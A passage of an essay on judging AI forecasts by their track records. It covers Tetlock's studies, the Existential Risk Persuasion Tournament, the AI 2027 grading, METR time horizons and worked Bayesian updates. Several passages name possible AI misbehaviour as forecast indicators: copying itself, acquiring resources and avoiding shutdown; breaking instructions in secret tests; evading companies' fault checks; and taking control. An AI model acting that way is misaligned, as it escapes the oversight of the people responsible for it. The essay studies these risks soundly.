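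In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of much longer forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose variables that change slowly, such as national borders and the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. Accuracy also declined faster with time on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage.

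So expertise can help over 25 years, at least when the process is slow and visible. Building a bomb takes a country many years and large, detectable plants. AI companies can go from one generation of models to the next in months, which makes AI harder for experts to forecast. There is little other evidence, because most old forecasts of ten years or more are too vague to score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

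When a forecast is too distant to score, the practical substitute is to score forecasts on nearer questions that bear on it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried this on a large scale in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Some questions had answers due in 2024, others in 2030, 2050 or 2100.

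The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its risk estimates are dated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

There are reasons not to rely on these figures. Commenters on the study's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. Experts have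 probably thought about their numbers more carefully, but nobody has shown how much that reduces the effect.

The institute also paid participants to predict each other's answers, as an early sign of who might be reliable. The best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. That is weak evidence of safety, because guessing other people's opinions is a different skill from being right about AI.

The participants most worried about AI and those least worried largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes will do little to show early on which group is right.

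### How the tournament forecasts turned out

Of the 172 questions, 38 have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The figures below are the probabilities the groups gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
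| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast has a logarithmic score of 3.8 and the experts' forecast has a score of 2.5. Both groups erred in the other direction on climate technology, expecting machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. The experts were further off on that question, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

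Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This supports Simon, who forecast by extending trends, though that method can never predict the first catastrophe of a new type.

The institute had hoped to use the short-run scores to decide whose long-run views to trust. It found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of existential risk. With so few questions, it could have missed a weak relationship, but for now a forecaster's good score on benchmarks is not a reason to trust their views on extinction.

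### Looking for cruxes

In 2023 the institute tried a more direct approach with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median worried participant still put that chance at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%.

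One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The study estimated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. The groups therefore seem to have differed mainly about how soon the danger would come and whether people would have time to deal with it, much as Simon and Ehrlich did.

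These figures also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is designed to stay current. It began in 2025 with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, who answer new questions every month for three years. In the first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. An OpenAI model had solved one of them, Navier-Stokes, by October 2026. The 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the solution came about fourteen years before the deadline. The monthly surveys let researchers check whether panel members change their other forecasts after a surprise like that.

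### Grading *AI 2027*

Although *AI 2027* is a scenario, it is fair to score its capability steps because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that their goal was "predictive accuracy". Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to roughly 75% with data up to July.

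The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. AI sped up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. Progress on coding tasks almost exactly matched the pace of the group's original model, but was only two-thirds as fast as a curve the group had published by mistake.

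The scenario begins in April 2025, and its rise from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, about 21 to 33 months after the start. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those figures by 0.65 puts the rise between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The group graded its own predictions, generously in some places and strictly in others, but it published every prediction and result for others to check.

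### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The group has also revised its forecasts repeatedly.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
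| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (the whole group) |

The 2028 figure comes from *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures its authors expected. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date forward by more than a year. A superhuman AI researcher is the same idea applied to the company's whole research staff.

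In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November change mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the fastest version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The model's forecast of the speed-up therefore gets a logarithmic score of at least 3.2, not much better than the superforecasters' score on the Mathematical Olympiad. The group admitted that the model had been wrong and could not yet explain why.

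Ehrlich and Ellsaesser failed to change their forecasts after a surprise, whereas the group has moved its dates both later and earlier. But an honest update can still be too large. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks progress could be very fast, yet puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if a law imposed long waits, the forecast would no longer apply, but it would not have been proved wrong.

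### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the measure that forecasters quote most often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people, mostly programmers and security specialists, to complete more than a hundred software tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

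P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

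By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced harder tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow tenfold in a year, reaching 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, by November 2027.

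Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has handled her own errors better than most. On January 14, 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. But in November METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, very close to her original median. The comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but she may have been too quick to conclude that she was wrong.

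AI models do less well on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this objection with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work with estimates based on METR's benchmark. For September, the benchmark-based estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

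Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could complete, a possibility Naam himself discusses. If β is 0.86, a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 15% of real requests are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon falls to a twenty-fifth of that 50% horizon. On these invented numbers, impossible requests shrink the figure fivefold, which is a large effect but far less than the factor of 133. Naam is probably right that real work is much harder for AI than tidy tasks are.

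Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps as a thermometer does. Going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 20 to 40. A forecaster can still be right or wrong about the number of hours, but a smooth curve of hours doesn't prove that ability is growing smoothly.

### Right about capability, right about catastrophe

The AI record so far covers only capability. Mowshowitz separates six events that people mix up when they talk about "timelines": AI reaching some level of ability, changing the physical world, taking over AI research, passing the point where people can no longer alter the outcome, visibly taking control, and killing everyone. A forecaster who correctly predicts when the early events happen can still be wrong about whether the later ones ever will.

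The distinction affects how much a reader should update. If catastrophe requires some capability, then:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(capability by that date) × P(catastrophe, given the capability)

A pessimist might think the capability would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time, and a skeptic 0.5%. If news like METR's report leads both to raise their probability of the capability arriving by 2030 from 50% to 80%, the pessimist's estimate of catastrophe rises from 10% to 16% and the skeptic's from 0.25% to 0.4%. The pessimist's estimate is still forty times the skeptic's. Only evidence about how capable systems behave, or how well people control them, can reduce that ratio.

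### A full update

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The pessimists think there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036, and the skeptics 0.5%. In December 2026 they agree on three indicators, each with a judge and a date.

| Indicator | Pessimists | Skeptics | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon reaches 270 hours by November 2027 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
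| In secret tests, models break their instructions more than half as often in 2028 as in 2026 | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| In 2028, companies' checks miss over a tenth of the faults that outside testers plant in new models | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A ratio above 1 favors the pessimists. Suppose the time horizon reaches 270 hours, rule-breaking falls by more than half, and the checks miss a fifth of the planted faults. The combined ratio is 1.4 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.4. The pessimists' total logarithmic score is 1.63 and the skeptics' is 1.97. The difference, 0.34, is the logarithm of 1.4.

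A reader who gave the pessimists' view a 20% chance had odds of 1 to 4, which now become 1.4 to 4, or 26%. Her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2036 rises from 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 6.4% to about 8%. The next table shows what three people should agree to believe after each result, if they accept the likelihoods.

| Result | Combined ratio | Committed pessimist | Undecided reader | Committed skeptic |
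|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| All three favor the pessimists | 6.1 | 98% | 60% | 11% |
| The mixed result | 1.4 | 93% | 26% | 3% |
| All three favor the skeptics | 0.1 | 47% | 2% | 0.2% |

The committed pessimist has agreed to put the chance of catastrophe below 50% if all three results go against her, and the skeptic has agreed to raise his estimate of the danger more than fivefold if they go against him. Neither can later dismiss the results without admitting that the likelihoods they signed were wrong.

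### Correlated indicators

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the indicators are independent under each view. These three are plausibly close to independent, though a company that is good at catching planted faults may also train models that break fewer rules.

Three capability indicators would be far from independent. A reader might add a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark to the time horizon, give all three a ratio of 1.4, and multiply them to get 2.7, which would raise her belief from 20% to 41%. But once the time horizon has reached 270 hours, both camps would expect the other scores to rise too. If the pessimists then give each rise a 95% chance and the skeptics 93%, each multiplies her odds by only about 1.02, and her belief ends up at 27%. The research group Epoch AI found that the three measures on which AI progress had clearly accelerated were concentrated in programming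 and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers. Much of the agreement between such measures may therefore have a single cause.

The 2022 tournament could mislead in the same way. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the unexpected improvement of language models produced all four outcomes, a fair figure is closer to 3 to 1. The November forecasts also share a source, METR's report. Treating the report, the AI Futures Project's revision and Cotra's essay as three separate reasons to expect fast progress counts the report three times.

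### Redefined terms

Definitions can also change after the evidence arrives. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it by observing *or expecting* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. But the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is less than a doubling. The forecast "AI doubles the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026" could therefore be true or false, depending on whether the judge counts expected progress and whether the judge includes speed-up from other causes.

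In the worked example, one such change would outweigh all the evidence. Rule-breaking fell by more than half, which favored the skeptics. If the pessimists persuaded the judge to count borderline cases, and the measured drop was then less than half, the ratio for that indicator would go from 0.5 to 2.2. The combined ratio would rise from 1.4 to 6.1, and the undecided reader's probability would rise from 26% to 60%, even though nothing in the world had changed.

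The changes need not be dishonest. METR had good reasons to replace its tasks, and the AI Futures Project had good reasons to look beyond coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. But a forecast made on the old definition should be scored on it. If the old measure no longer exists, the two sides can agree on a substitute before seeing its results, or cancel the question and leave the odds unchanged.
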